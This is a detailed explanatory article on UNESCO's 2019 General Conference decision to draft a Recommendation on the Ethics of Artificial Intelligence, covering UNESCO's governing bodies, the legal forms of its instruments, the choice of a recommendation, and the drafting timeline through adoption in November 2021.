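# UNESCO's 2019 decision to draft a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

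## Who decides at UNESCO, and what is a recommendation?

In November 2019 the General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, decided that UNESCO should prepare an international text on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of a recommendation. It told the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, to bring a draft to its next session, in 2021. The decision is 40 C/Resolution 37, where "40 C" stands for the General Conference's 40th session.

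At UNESCO, a "recommendation" is a specific legal instrument with its own voting rule and drafting procedure. Unlike ordinary advice, it gives member states some duties once it has been adopted.

### Who can propose and who can vote

Article III of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) establishes UNESCO's three organs, the General Conference, the Executive Board and the Secretariat. The constitution dates from 1945, and the member states have amended it many times since.

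The General Conference is the assembly of all member states. Under Article IV, it meets in ordinary session every two years, each state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its dues for the current and previous years, unless the Conference excuses it. The Conference sets UNESCO's policies and main lines of work, and is the only body that can adopt conventions and recommendations.

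Article V gives the work between sessions to the Executive Board. The General Conference elects 58 member states to the Board, which meets at least four times in each two-year period. The Board prepares the Conference's agenda and oversees the programme that the Conference has adopted. Each elected state appoints a representative, so the Board's debates, like the Conference's, are among governments.

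The Director-General heads the Secretariat, UNESCO's staff. The Board nominates a candidate, and the Conference appoints them for a four-year term, renewable once. Under Article VI, the Director-General takes part in every meeting of both governing bodies and formulates proposals for them, but cannot vote. Azoulay could therefore start a discussion about AI, commission papers for it and later organise the drafting, but she could not decide that UNESCO would draw up an instrument.

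COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, has even less formal power. The Executive Board set it up in May 1998, and UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998) provide for 18 members, whom the Director-General appoints and who serve "in a personal capacity" rather than as government representatives. Under Article 2, they advise UNESCO on its programme in the ethics of science and technology, look for early signs of risk, advise decision-makers and provide a forum for debate. The Director-General draws up the agenda for COMEST's sessions after consulting its president. COMEST sends its reports and recommendations to the Director-General, who passes the results on to the governing bodies under Article 9. The Board can rewrite the Statutes at any time.

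COMEST can argue that UNESCO should write an instrument on some subject, but it cannot choose the instrument's form or adopt it. In *COMEST* (2021), Leiv Sydnes, a Norwegian professor emeritus and former president of the international chemistry union IUPAC, calls the commission an advisory body and a forum of reflection. In UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who were about to start drafting, the Secretariat similarly described COMEST's study of AI ethics as the "technical basis" for the discussion at the 40th session. That seems a fair description, since COMEST supplied the analysis but governments made the decision.

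### Convention, recommendation, declaration

UNESCO has three kinds of norm-making text, which it calls "standard-setting instruments": conventions, recommendations and declarations. Article IV(4) of the Constitution covers conventions and recommendations. Separate Rules of Procedure ("the Rules" from here on) cover the same two instruments in more detail, and UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) prints them in full. Declarations appear in neither Article IV(4) nor the Rules, and most of the differences between a declaration and a recommendation follow from this.

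| | Convention | Recommendation | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for adoption | Two thirds: Constitution, Article IV(4); Rules, Article 12(1) | Simple: Constitution, Article IV(4); Rules, Article 12(2) | No special rule; the general rule of a simple majority in Article IV(8)(a) of the Constitution applies |
| Legal force | Binds the states that ratify it | Does not bind | Does not bind |
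| Duties of states afterwards | Submit it to the competent national authorities within a year: Article IV(4). Report on action taken: Article VIII | The same two duties | None under these articles; the adopting resolution may call for follow-up |

A convention is a treaty. The General Conference adopts it, and each state then decides whether to ratify it, so a convention can be adopted and still bind very few countries.

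Under Article 1 of the Rules, the General Conference uses a recommendation to set out "principles and norms" for regulating a question internationally. It invites states to take legislative or other steps to apply those norms at home, in keeping with their own constitutional practice. States do not ratify a recommendation. If 150 states vote, 76 votes are enough to adopt a recommendation, while a convention would need 100.

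The norms in a recommendation are therefore optional, and governments have cited this when it helped their case. In the 2021 negotiations on the AI text, two delegations wanted one paragraph to mention domestic legislation. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and that everyone understood each country's laws would be respected.

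Member states have some duties after a recommendation is adopted. Under Article IV(4) of UNESCO's Constitution, each state "shall" submit the recommendation to its competent authorities, meaning the domestic bodies with the power to act on it, within a year of the close of the session. Under Article VIII, it "shall" also report to UNESCO on what it has done. Because every member state has accepted the Constitution, these duties apply even to states that voted against the recommendation. A government may choose not to act on the substance, but it is still supposed to submit the text to those authorities and report to UNESCO that it took no action.

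How often a state must report has varied. In the 1996 edition of the Rules, Article 16 required a first report before the next ordinary session of the General Conference, and further reports if the Conference asked for them. By 2020 UNESCO was describing the normal cycle as one report about every four years. A subsidiary committee of the Executive Board examines the reports. *UNESCO instruments*, an overview of UNESCO's texts on schooling by the organisation Right to Education, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. That may be true politically, but the legal duty is to submit and to report, and the reporting articles of the Rules contain no penalty for a state that does not report.

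The Rules do not apply to declarations, which set out principles "intended to inspire the action of Member States", according to a summary of UNESCO's collected instruments. A 1978 General Conference resolution, which the UNESCO manual reproduces in a footnote, leaves the timetable for any instrument "other than an international convention or a recommendation" to be fixed case by case.

Declarations can also have follow-up. When the General Conference adopted UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* in 2005, its resolution called on states to make every effort to give effect to the principles, through legislation or otherwise, and to notify the Director-General regularly of the steps they had taken. On paper this is close to a reporting duty, but the Conference has to write it into the resolution for each declaration, and it "calls upon" states to comply. The obligation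 to report on a recommendation already exists before the text is drafted.

### The steps from proposal to adoption

The Rules also fix the order in which things have to happen. Leaving out the deadlines, a recommendation goes through these stages:

1. **Preliminary study.** Under Article 3 no new proposal can go on the General Conference's provisional agenda without a study of the technical and legal aspects of the problem.
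2. **Executive Board.** The Board has to examine the proposal before the Conference does. Under Article 4 it may add comments, or it may order a more thorough study from the Secretariat or from experts. The Director-General then sends the preliminary study and the Board's observations to all member states under Article 5.
3. **First decision of the General Conference.** Under Article 6 the Conference decides whether the question should be regulated internationally at all, how far, and whether by a convention or a recommendation. Article 7 allows it to put the matter off to a later session and ask the Director-General for a report in the meantime.
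4. **Draft and consultation.** Under Article 10 the Director-General prepares a preliminary report, which may include a first draft. Member states comment on it, and the Director-General uses their comments to produce a final report with one or more draft texts.
5. **Special committee.** If the Conference has so decided, technical and legal experts whom the member states appoint go through the draft and approve a version of it. Otherwise the Director-General's text goes straight to the Conference.
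6. **Adoption.** The Conference debates the draft, considers amendments and votes, under Articles 11 and 12.

The November 2019 resolution was the decision that Article 6 provides for. Article 9 prohibits the Conference from voting on the finished text before the next ordinary session, so states always vote twice. In the first vote, they choose a subject and a form, and they need not have a draft in front of them. This order is odd compared with how a parliament handles a bill, but it means that states argue early, when there is little text, about whether to have a recommendation or something else.

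The first decision needs only a simple majority under Article 8, even if the Conference chooses a convention. The two-thirds requirement applies later, at adoption. If a convention then wins a simple majority but not two thirds, Article 13 lets the Conference turn it into a draft recommendation. The Rules provide no way to turn a recommendation into a convention, so a Conference that starts with a recommendation and later wants a convention would have to begin again or use Article 20. That article lets two thirds of the states suspend parts of the Rules in special circumstances, but not the articles that set the majorities for the first decision and for adoption.

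The General Conference expressly required the Director-General to follow this procedure for the AI text, according to the cover note to UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Azoulay added two steps that Article 10 does not require. She had a group of 24 independent experts write the first draft, and UNESCO consulted interested groups worldwide before the draft went to governments.

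Unlike the expert group, the special committee was an intergovernmental meeting ("category II" in UNESCO's regulations), where the main participants represent their governments. COMEST is a category V advisory committee, whose members act in a private capacity. The descriptions of all these bodies use the word "experts", which is confusing, but only the special committee's experts represented governments.

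### How AI ethics reached the agenda

UNESCO had some claim to the subject before 2018. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005, governments asked it to lead international work on the ethics of the information society. COMEST had been studying the ethics of new technologies since its first session, in Oslo in 1999, and in 2017 it produced a report on the ethics of robotics. It then began a report on the Internet of Things, the networking of everyday objects. COMEST was still working on that report while it prepared its AI study, according to *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence*, a session page from a 2019 forum of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

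The push for an instrument came from the Director-General. In its 2021 press release on the adoption of the text, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, UNESCO credits Azoulay with launching the project in 2018. This is an organisation's account of its own success, but publications from 2018 support it. That summer, UNESCO's magazine devoted most of an issue to the subject (The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In an interview in that issue, Azoulay spoke of establishing "a common global foundation of ethical principles". The editorial called an international regulatory instrument essential and said UNESCO was already "in the process of undertaking" it.

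That was formally premature, because no governing body had yet decided anything. The magazine also carries a notice that its articles do not commit the organisation. Azoulay herself was more careful in a December 2018 article for the *UN Chronicle*, a United Nations magazine (2018). She listed problems including privacy, gender stereotypes in programming, and accountability when decisions are fully automated. She wrote that the many separate initiatives on AI ethics needed better coordination, and warned of a "pick-and-choose" approach if the discussion was not global. UNESCO would hold debates in several regions, the first of which had just taken place in Marrakech, and these "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States," to a set of key principles. She cited UNESCO's instruments on the human genome (1997) and on bioethics (2005) as examples of its experience with normative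 texts. Both are declarations, so a recommendation was not yet the obvious form.

The formal process began in August 2018, when UNESCO asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. COMEST gave the work to an extended working group, since Article 3 of its Statutes allows it to bring in specialists on particular subjects. The group finished in February 2019 and favoured a standard-setting instrument. A UNESCO press release of 6 March, which appears in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019), announced that the study would go to the Executive Board in April to open the discussion with member states.

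## Why a recommendation and not a declaration or a convention?

COMEST's extended working group had fifteen members: eleven from COMEST, three outside experts and one UNESCO staff member. Its coordinators were Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, and Marie-Hélène Parizeau of Laval University in Quebec, then COMEST's president. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019), the Spanish version of the document that went to the General Conference, reprints the group's study of 26 February 2019 and the paper in which the Director-General put the question to the Executive Board ("the Board paper").

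Most of the study deals with AI's effects on education, science, culture and communication, the fields UNESCO works in. The legal form comes up only in the last chapter, where the working group compared a declaration with a recommendation and argued for the latter in paragraphs 99 to 104.

### The AI ethics texts of early 2019

The argument starts from the number of statements on AI ethics that already existed. Five of them matter most here:

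- **The Asilomar AI Principles** (2017), 23 principles from a conference in California that the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, organised. Some concern research culture, and others concern long-term risks such as AI systems that improve themselves.
- **The Montreal Declaration** (2018), ten principles that the University of Montreal published after a public consultation.
- **The Toronto Declaration** (2018), in which Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now applied human rights law to discrimination by machine learning systems.
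- **Ethically Aligned Design**, a long guide for engineers and designers from the IEEE, the international body of electrical and electronics engineers. The working group used the second draft.
- **The guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group**, which published a draft on "trustworthy AI" in December 2018 and the final version the following April.

These texts had different authors and readers, and their principles differed. The Toronto Declaration covers remedies for people who suffer discrimination but not self-improving systems. The Asilomar principles cover self-improving systems but include little about such remedies.

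The working group also cited ten principles from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, and policy reports from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that works on economic policy, had an expert group drafting its own principles. Among the working group's members, Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, also belonged to the OECD expert group, and Hagit Messer-Yaron, an Israeli professor of electrical engineering, sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative.

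### The case against a declaration

UNESCO could have issued a declaration, which the working group expected to be quicker. But the group worried that governments might agree only on abstract principles and that the result might not stand out among the many competing frameworks. Another drawback was that a declaration would not bind anyone.

A recommendation would take more time, but the group argued that it would let UNESCO go beyond principles to specific proposals and would require states to report on what they had done. The text could also concentrate on culture, education, science and communication. Because the OECD approached AI mainly as an economic matter, this focus would complement its work rather than overlap with it.

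The working group wanted the recommendation to have two parts, a set of principles and a set of tools to help states apply them. It suggested twelve principles: human rights, inclusiveness, human flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, public awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance, and sustainability. These added little to earlier texts, so any new contribution from UNESCO would have to come from the tools and from the detail on its own fields.

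The Board paper's summary of the study illustrates that detail. Schools would teach basic AI literacy, and engineers would be trained in ethics. Cultural policy would have to address artists' rights and pay when machines produce creative work. Developers would need to look for gender bias in algorithm design as well as in the data, and any assessment of AI's environmental impact would cover the whole production cycle. An economic organisation would probably not have started with most of these subjects, so the claim that UNESCO could complement the OECD seems reasonable.

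### Does the argument hold up?

Neither a recommendation nor a declaration binds states, so the lack of binding force cannot be a reason to prefer one over the other.

COMEST and the Secretariat both supported a recommendation, but COMEST treated its non-binding character as a fault, while the Secretariat seems to have seen it as a merit from the start. In the Board paper, UNESCO presented it as an advantage because it made the instrument more flexible and better suited to the complexity of the ethical questions. The Board paper also claims, without saying which reports it means, that the various reports mentioned in COMEST's study all conclude that a non-binding global recommendation is desirable and urgent. The study's sources include a design guide for engineers and several national policy reports, and it is hard to believe that all of them called for this kind of instrument.

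Without the point about binding force, the case rests on specificity and reporting.

Specificity is the weaker argument for choosing a recommendation over a declaration. Nothing in UNESCO's rules prevents a declaration from containing detailed proposals. The working group may have been right in practice, since delegates drafting a declaration tend to expect general principles, but that is a prediction about how governments negotiate. A recommendation can also be vague. In the passage on open data in the text it adopted in 2021, the General Conference asks member states to "consider reviewing" their policies and regulatory frameworks. The subject is specific enough (open repositories for publicly funded data and source code, for example), but a government could comply just by meeting to discuss a review.

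The reporting argument is better. States have a standing duty to report on a recommendation, but the resolution on the 2005 bioethics declaration shows that they can also be asked to report on a declaration, so the difference is real but smaller than a contrast between "reporting" and "no reporting" suggests. According to UNESCO's summary of the Board's debate, many members who favoured a recommendation valued reporting as a way to support capacity-building, exchange knowledge and identify good practices. The summary does not mention using reports to check whether governments had followed the text.

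The more elaborate procedure for a recommendation added little time, at least compared with UNESCO's most recent declaration in the field. The General Conference ordered a declaration on the ethics of climate change in 2015 and adopted it in 2017. The AI recommendation also took two years, from 2019 to 2021.

A recommendation was still somewhat unusual for UNESCO in the ethics of science and technology. The Board paper lists five instruments as evidence of its experience in the field. Four are declarations: the two that Azoulay had cited in 2018, one on human genetic data (2003) and one on climate change (2017). The fifth, on science and scientific researchers (2017), is a recommendation.

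Any distinction UNESCO might have gained by choosing a recommendation disappeared in May 2019, when the OECD Council adopted its AI principles in the same form. UNESCO did have far more members, 193 states to the OECD's 36, and the Board paper emphasises this, presenting UNESCO as a place where developed and developing countries could discuss AI ethics together. That is a strong argument for having a UNESCO text, but it does not help to choose between a recommendation and a declaration, since the same states would have adopted either.

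### Where was the convention?

COMEST's comparison left out conventions, which are UNESCO's only binding instruments. This is odd, since the Rules provide for conventions as the only alternative to a recommendation.

The Board paper mentions a convention once, in paragraph 14, where the Secretariat listed declaration, recommendation and convention as the possible forms and noted that the choice belonged to the General Conference. The Secretariat then argued for a recommendation without giving any reason against a convention. UNESCO's account of the Board debate reports no proposal for a convention and no objection to one. Because the account does not attribute views to named governments, readers cannot tell from it whether a delegation raised the idea in passing.

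Before the Board met, Fabrizio Hochschild, a senior United Nations official, warned about non-binding agreements in general. He was speaking at "Principles for AI: Towards a Humanistic Approach?", a conference UNESCO held at its Paris headquarters on 4 March 2019 during Mobile Learning Week, its yearly event on technology in education, whose theme that year was AI. Participants called for a rights-based governance of AI, in the words of the press release that UP' Magazine reprinted.

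COMEST had finished its study six days before Hochschild's warning, but the Secretariat still had time to respond. The Board paper refers to the Paris conference as a past event, so the Secretariat wrote or at least updated it afterwards, and the paper still describes the lack of binding force as a strength. To answer Hochschild directly, it would have had to explain why flexibility was worth more than obligation in this case.

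There are plausible reasons for passing over a convention, although neither COMEST nor the Secretariat put them forward in 2019. A convention would have needed a two-thirds majority, and the countries with the largest AI industries might well have declined to ratify it. It would probably also have taken longer. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights, set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and opened the resulting convention for signature in September 2024. UNESCO completed its recommendation in half that time.

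### Has the reporting worked?

In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published version of the final 2021 text, the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". The OECD's online database of AI policies also describes implementation as voluntary in its entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

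When UNESCO presented the agreement, journalists asked what future an essentially non-binding text would have, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. This answer was weak, and COMEST had given them a better one in 2019, which was that states would have to report. The officials did not use it in Inter Press Service's account of the exchange.

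UNESCO's leaders still present implementation as unfinished. When its fourth global forum on AI ethics opened in Riyadh in September 2026, the deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The forum was meant to explore how to turn ethical principles into practice. COMEST had set a similar task for the second half of the recommendation, which was to contain the tools for states.

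The most used tool so far is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions about a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. UNESCO explains in its 2023 guide to the method that member states asked for it because they were at different stages of AI development and wanted help working out where they stood. UNESCO launched it in Prague in December 2022, at its first global forum.

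The most recent overall figure comes from UNESCO (2025), a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology that met in November of that year. Over 70 countries, a little more than a third of UNESCO's members, were then carrying out the assessment. That is up from about 50, including 14 in Latin America, in an older, undated article on indicelatam.cl. The submission also mentions insights from 28 assessments in African countries.

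However, "carrying out" is a loose category. The figure of 70 includes both countries that have finished, like Chile, and countries that have barely started, and the 2025 submission does not separate them. Chile was the first country to complete and publish its report, in less than a year. The UN's development programme (UNDP) released Bangladesh's much later, in November 2025, as *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). India launched its report at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, after consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative* reports that Kazakhstan was only beginning in May 2026.

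These numbers also don't measure what COMEST promised. A readiness assessment is a study of a country that its government chooses to have, with UNESCO's support. In Chile, UNESCO hired a local consulting firm to do the work with the government. The constitutional report is a government's own account of what it has done, and every member state must submit one. On the usual four-year cycle, a first round would have been due around 2025. The submission doesn't give the number of states that have reported, so the 70 countries are evidence that governments want UNESCO's help, but not much evidence of whether the reporting duty works.

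The assessments also depend heavily on donors. According to the submission, they have had support from the Patrick McGovern Foundation, a private charity, in 15 countries and from the Japanese government in 24, while the European Commission is helping to test the method in 18, along with a second UNESCO tool for judging the ethical impact of AI systems. If these groups do not overlap, donors have been involved in 57 countries, most of the total. A reporting duty that comes with membership does not depend on donor funding in the same way.

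The findings are mostly facts about a country's capacity, and they do not show whether a government follows the recommendation's norms on, say, transparency or human oversight. In Kenya, the assessment put internet connectivity at 17% in rural areas and 44% in towns, and found that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its national income on research and development. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside. The choice of examples is partly explained by the UN commission's request for information about obstacles to using AI in science.

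UNESCO claims the clearest effect on policy in Chile. The assessment there found that ministries coordinated poorly on data. Afterwards Chile worked on a technical standard for open data, relaunched its open data portal and passed a cybersecurity law that created a national agency. The data measures match the problem the assessment identified. The law is less convincing as a result of the assessment, because the government had sent the bill to Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the method.

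## What did the Executive Board and the General Conference decide, and by when was the text due?

The Executive Board took up the ethics of AI at its 206th session in April 2019. UNESCO's *Provisional Agenda and Timetable of Work* (2019), dated 8 March, lists the subject as item 42, a preliminary study on a "possible standard-setting instrument" for AI ethics. Azoulay had proposed the item, and the Secretariat suggested sending it first to the Programme and External Relations Commission, which handles the Board's programme questions.

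Item 42 was second to last on the agenda, among the "additional items". Member states had proposed the other eight items in that group. Item 42 probably came so late because COMEST's working group had finished its study only ten days before the date of the agenda.

In 206 EX/Decision 42, the Board mainly passed the question on to the General Conference. MEXT's *２０２０－２０２１年のユネスコ活動に関する方針（答申案）* (2020), a draft policy paper from Japan's education ministry, describes the position after April. The Secretariat had proposed an instrument, and the Conference was going to discuss the proposal again in November, in light of what other international organisations were doing. If the Conference agreed, the ministry expected further discussion in COMEST and a new panel of experts. The paper does not suggest that the Board had already settled on a recommendation.

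### The open science item

At the same session the Board dealt with a very similar proposal on open science, the effort to make research publications, data and methods freely available. Azoulay had also proposed this item, and it went to the same commission. For this item, the Secretariat printed a proposed decision in the March agenda, under which the Conference would invite the Director-General to submit a draft text "in the form of a recommendation" to the 41st session if resources were available.

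The commission's version was more cautious. In UNESCO's *Draft Decisions Recommended by the Programme and External Relations Commission* (2019), dated 15 April, the Conference would only consider whether a "standard-setting instrument" on open science was desirable. The commission dropped the 2021 deadline and the condition about resources. It also wanted more intergovernmental consultations, held in person, and a roadmap for the Board's next session. It no longer treated a recommendation as the chosen form, though the consultations were to prepare for the "possible elaboration" of one.

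There is no sign that the commission changed the AI item in the same way. Part I of its draft decisions covers open science but not AI, so a line-by-line comparison isn't possible, and the March agenda has no proposed decision beside item 42. The title of the AI item was neutral from the start and stayed the same until November. The Secretariat had argued for a recommendation in the Board paper rather than in the title, so the title had no "recommendation" to remove.

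Titles are weak evidence. When open science reached the General Conference, its title again referred to "a recommendation", despite the commission's changes in April. The caution did not delay the open science recommendation, which the Conference adopted in November 2021, at the same session as the one on AI.

### The Board returns to AI in October

The Board returned to AI before the Conference met, at its 207th session from 9 to 23 October 2019. It examined a survey of other international organisations' work on AI and of existing legal frameworks, according to MEXT's report on the session, *第207回ユネスコ執行委員会の結果について（報告）* (2020). The Board had most likely asked for the survey in April, because the survey was item 5.I.A and UNESCO had used the number 5 on the April agenda for follow-up to earlier decisions.

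Board members added a passage on the needs of developing countries, including technology transfer, capacity-building, education and access to data. They then adopted a decision encouraging the Director-General to keep taking into account the work of other intergovernmental organisations. The commission's April text on open science has a similar passage on the digital and knowledge divides between developing and developed countries.

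UNESCO later cited the October decision, 207 EX/Decision 5.I.A, in its working paper for the drafting experts as a basis for their group, along with the General Conference's resolution and 206 EX/Decision 42. The experts were also supposed to look at texts from other organisations, including ones from the Global South.

### 40 C/Resolution 37

At the General Conference, AI was item 5.24. In UNESCO's *Organization of the Work of the Session* (2019), the Secretariat assigned it to the commission on social and human sciences (the SHS Commission), while open science, item 5.20, went to the natural sciences commission. The SHS Commission met for four half-days on 20 and 21 November, dates that MEXT's *第40回ユネスコ総会の結果について（報告）* (2020) confirms. It had about twelve hours for nine items, including AI, the next budget, a World Logic Day and UNESCO's project on the history of slavery. The commission then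 reported to the plenary, which makes the final decision.

Four elements of the resolution are known from UNESCO's later documents.

In its central decision, as worded in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the Conference found it "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to prepare an instrument on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation". The Conference thereby made the choice that Article 6 of the Rules calls for.

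The Conference also set a deadline by inviting Azoulay to submit a draft, prepared according to the Rules, to its 41st session in 2021. In the preamble to the final text, UNESCO says the Conference "mandated" the Director-General to prepare the instrument. That wording is firmer, but the difference is mostly a matter of politeness, because the Director-General could hardly have declined.

Third, the Conference asked the Director-General to ensure a sufficient number of intergovernmental consultations while the text was being prepared. "Sufficient" is vague, but governments relied on this clause in 2021 to add several weeks of talks.

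Finally, according to UNESCO, the Conference justified the organisation's involvement by recognising its "strong comparative advantage", which came from its universal membership and expertise in many disciplines. This is the Secretariat's paraphrase, in a paper meant to explain to the experts why their work was important, so it may be a little flattering.

None of these accounts includes a funding condition like the one in the original open science proposal. Money was less tight than usual at the time. In UNESCO Uganda's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019*, Azoulay welcomes the member states' agreement to increase their contributions after more than 20 years of cuts and setbacks. UNESCO still relied on donors to fund much of the drafting. Japan paid for the experts' working paper and supported the work that followed. The Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first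 session of the special committee, and Japan supported the second.

### 26 or 27 November, and was there a vote?

Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, lists two dates for the resolution in its entry *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The heading has 27 November 2019, but the description has 26 November. Either day is possible, since the plenary planned to take the commissions' reports from 25 to 27 November.

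The 26th, the date in the tracker's description, is probably correct. The tracker's editors seem to file decisions under the last day of a session, which was the 27th for the 40th session. The tracker also dates the final text to 24 November 2021, the last day of the 41st session, but *人工智能伦理问题建议书* (2022), UNESCO's Chinese edition of the Recommendation, gives 23 November.

The same description refers to a "resolution vote", but this is weak evidence that states actually voted, because the description is a one-sentence summary that also calls the body the "UN General Conference". UNESCO's drafting documents from 2020 and 2021 refer to the resolution repeatedly but never give a vote count. The Conference probably adopted it by consensus on the SHS Commission's report, though this is an inference.

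### Counting back from November 2021

The Conference chose its next ordinary session, the earliest at which the Rules allow it to vote on a finished text. That session, the 41st, opened on 9 November 2021, according to MEXT's *第41回ユネスコ総会（結果報告）* (2022). The Secretariat had much less time for drafting than the two years between sessions.

Under Article 10 of the Rules, the first draft is due to governments fourteen months before the session opens, their comments ten months before, and the final report seven months before. UNESCO's papers on the AI text do not state these periods, but the dates UNESCO set fit them closely.

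| Stage | Latest date under the Rules | Plan in April 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write a first version | None | End of April 2020 | Version dated 15 May 2020 |
| Public consultation | None | May to July 2020 | June to August 2020 |
| Draft goes to governments | 9 September 2020 | After mid-September 2020 | September 2020 (draft dated 7 September) |
| Governments send comments | 9 January 2021 | Not specified | By 31 December 2020 |
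| Final report goes to governments | 9 April 2021 | Not specified | March 2021 |
| Special committee negotiates | None | During 2021 | 26–30 April and 21–25 June 2021 |
| General Conference adopts | Session opens 9 November 2021 | 2021 | 23 November 2021 |

The September 2020 deadline was the hardest to meet. Azoulay had a little over nine months after the 40th session closed to find experts, have them write a text, consult the public and have the experts revise it. She appointed the experts in March, when at least a third of that time had passed. If the draft had been seriously late, the Conference would have had to suspend the deadline by a two-thirds vote or wait until 2023.

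In the working paper of 10 April 2020, the Secretariat expected to finish the revised draft by mid-September, which was already a few days after the limit. The Secretariat may not yet have known when the 2021 session would open, but even an opening on 12 November, as in 2019, would have put the limit at 12 September.

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the experts prepared, is dated 7 September, two days before the deadline. UNESCO gives only the month it sent the draft to governments, so it may still have reached them a few days late, though nobody seems to have objected.

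### Six weeks online

The 24 drafters, known as the Ad Hoc Expert Group, came from all of UNESCO's regions. They were free to decide the content and structure of their draft, but governments would negotiate the final version.

Azoulay appointed the 24 drafters just as the COVID-19 pandemic began to close borders. They worked online from the end of March until the beginning of May, according to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). In about six weeks, including the time the Secretariat needed to start the discussion, they had to produce a text good enough to translate and send straight to governments and other interested groups.

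The experts finished about two weeks behind the plan of 10 April, and the public consultation ran a month behind. The plan provided for a five-day meeting in late August or early September for the experts to revise the text, and they kept to the September date. The pandemic therefore changed how the experts worked more than when they finished. But the April plan already took the pandemic into account, so the delay may have been longer relative to whatever schedule UNESCO had intended in late 2019.

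Governments then had until 31 December 2020 to comment, nine days less than the Rules would have allowed. According to UNESCO, 48 member states (a quarter of the membership) and two observers replied, many proposing specific changes to the text. The Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working through the replies.

### The special committee runs out of time

Azoulay called the special committee together under the 2019 resolution and a further decision of the Board, 210 EX/Decision 35. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. This meeting was online too.

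The first session, from 26 to 30 April, went slowly. The draft had a preamble and 141 numbered paragraphs, and after five days the committee still had to discuss the preamble and everything from paragraph 26 onwards. It had also left at least five of the earlier paragraphs in brackets because governments had not agreed on them. At that speed, the remaining numbered paragraphs would have taken more than 20 further days, and the second session was only five days long.

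The committee decided to hold extra talks between the two sessions, in line with the Conference's 2019 request for a sufficient number of intergovernmental consultations. On 17 May the Secretariat circulated the amendments from the first session and invited more. It sent out the combined text on 31 May, three weeks before the second session.

In those three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries held extra talks for more than 40 hours over 12 days. They reached paragraph 134 and dealt with over 300 amendments, averaging about eight minutes each. Some paragraphs took hours, so many others must have gone through very quickly. Delegates often withdrew amendments that had found no support.

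The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, influenced the pace considerably. In April he had persuaded the states to discuss only amendments that were important to a country, concerned substance and did not repeat an earlier debate. He sent difficult points to working groups that any state could join, and he refused to open discussion of new amendments submitted after the deadline.

The talks had no decision-making power. The committee had to approve the results paragraph by paragraph in June, and any state could ask to reopen a point, which some did. The committee kept most of the results because the same people attended both meetings. The arrangement also left 32 of the 102 participating states out of most of the detailed bargaining, although the Secretariat regularly sent the outcomes to every member state.

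UNESCO attributed the slow start to the number of amendments and the time they took, which would have been a problem in Paris as well as online. The online format may have helped afterwards, because bringing 130 experts to Paris at two weeks' notice for 12 days of talks would have been much harder and more expensive. In April 2019 the Board's commission had asked for in-person consultations on open science. A similar condition in the AI resolution would have been very awkward by 2021.

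The committee finished its text on time, and UNESCO submitted it to the 41st session, which met mainly in person with an option to join online. The SHS Commission met from 15 to 17 November 2021. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a set of slides from Japan's communications ministry (総務省), some governments proposed further changes there or in the plenary, but no substantive ones were accepted. The Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November, one day before the session closed.

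## What did member states say?

UNESCO's summaries don't record the individual positions of most of the governments that took part in the 2019 decision. The Executive Board keeps summary records of its plenary meetings, but its commissions report decisions rather than speeches. Each item in UNESCO's *Draft decisions recommended by the Programme and External Relations Commission (PX)* (2019) begins with "After considering this item", followed directly by the proposed text. States' names appear only where they submitted a draft themselves, as seven Arab and African states did on Palestine.

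The Board's March 2019 agenda also does not show which states supported the AI ethics item, which has no list of sponsors because Azoulay proposed it herself. The same agenda lists 35 states as sponsors of a proposal for an International Day of Education, so those states are on record as supporting it.

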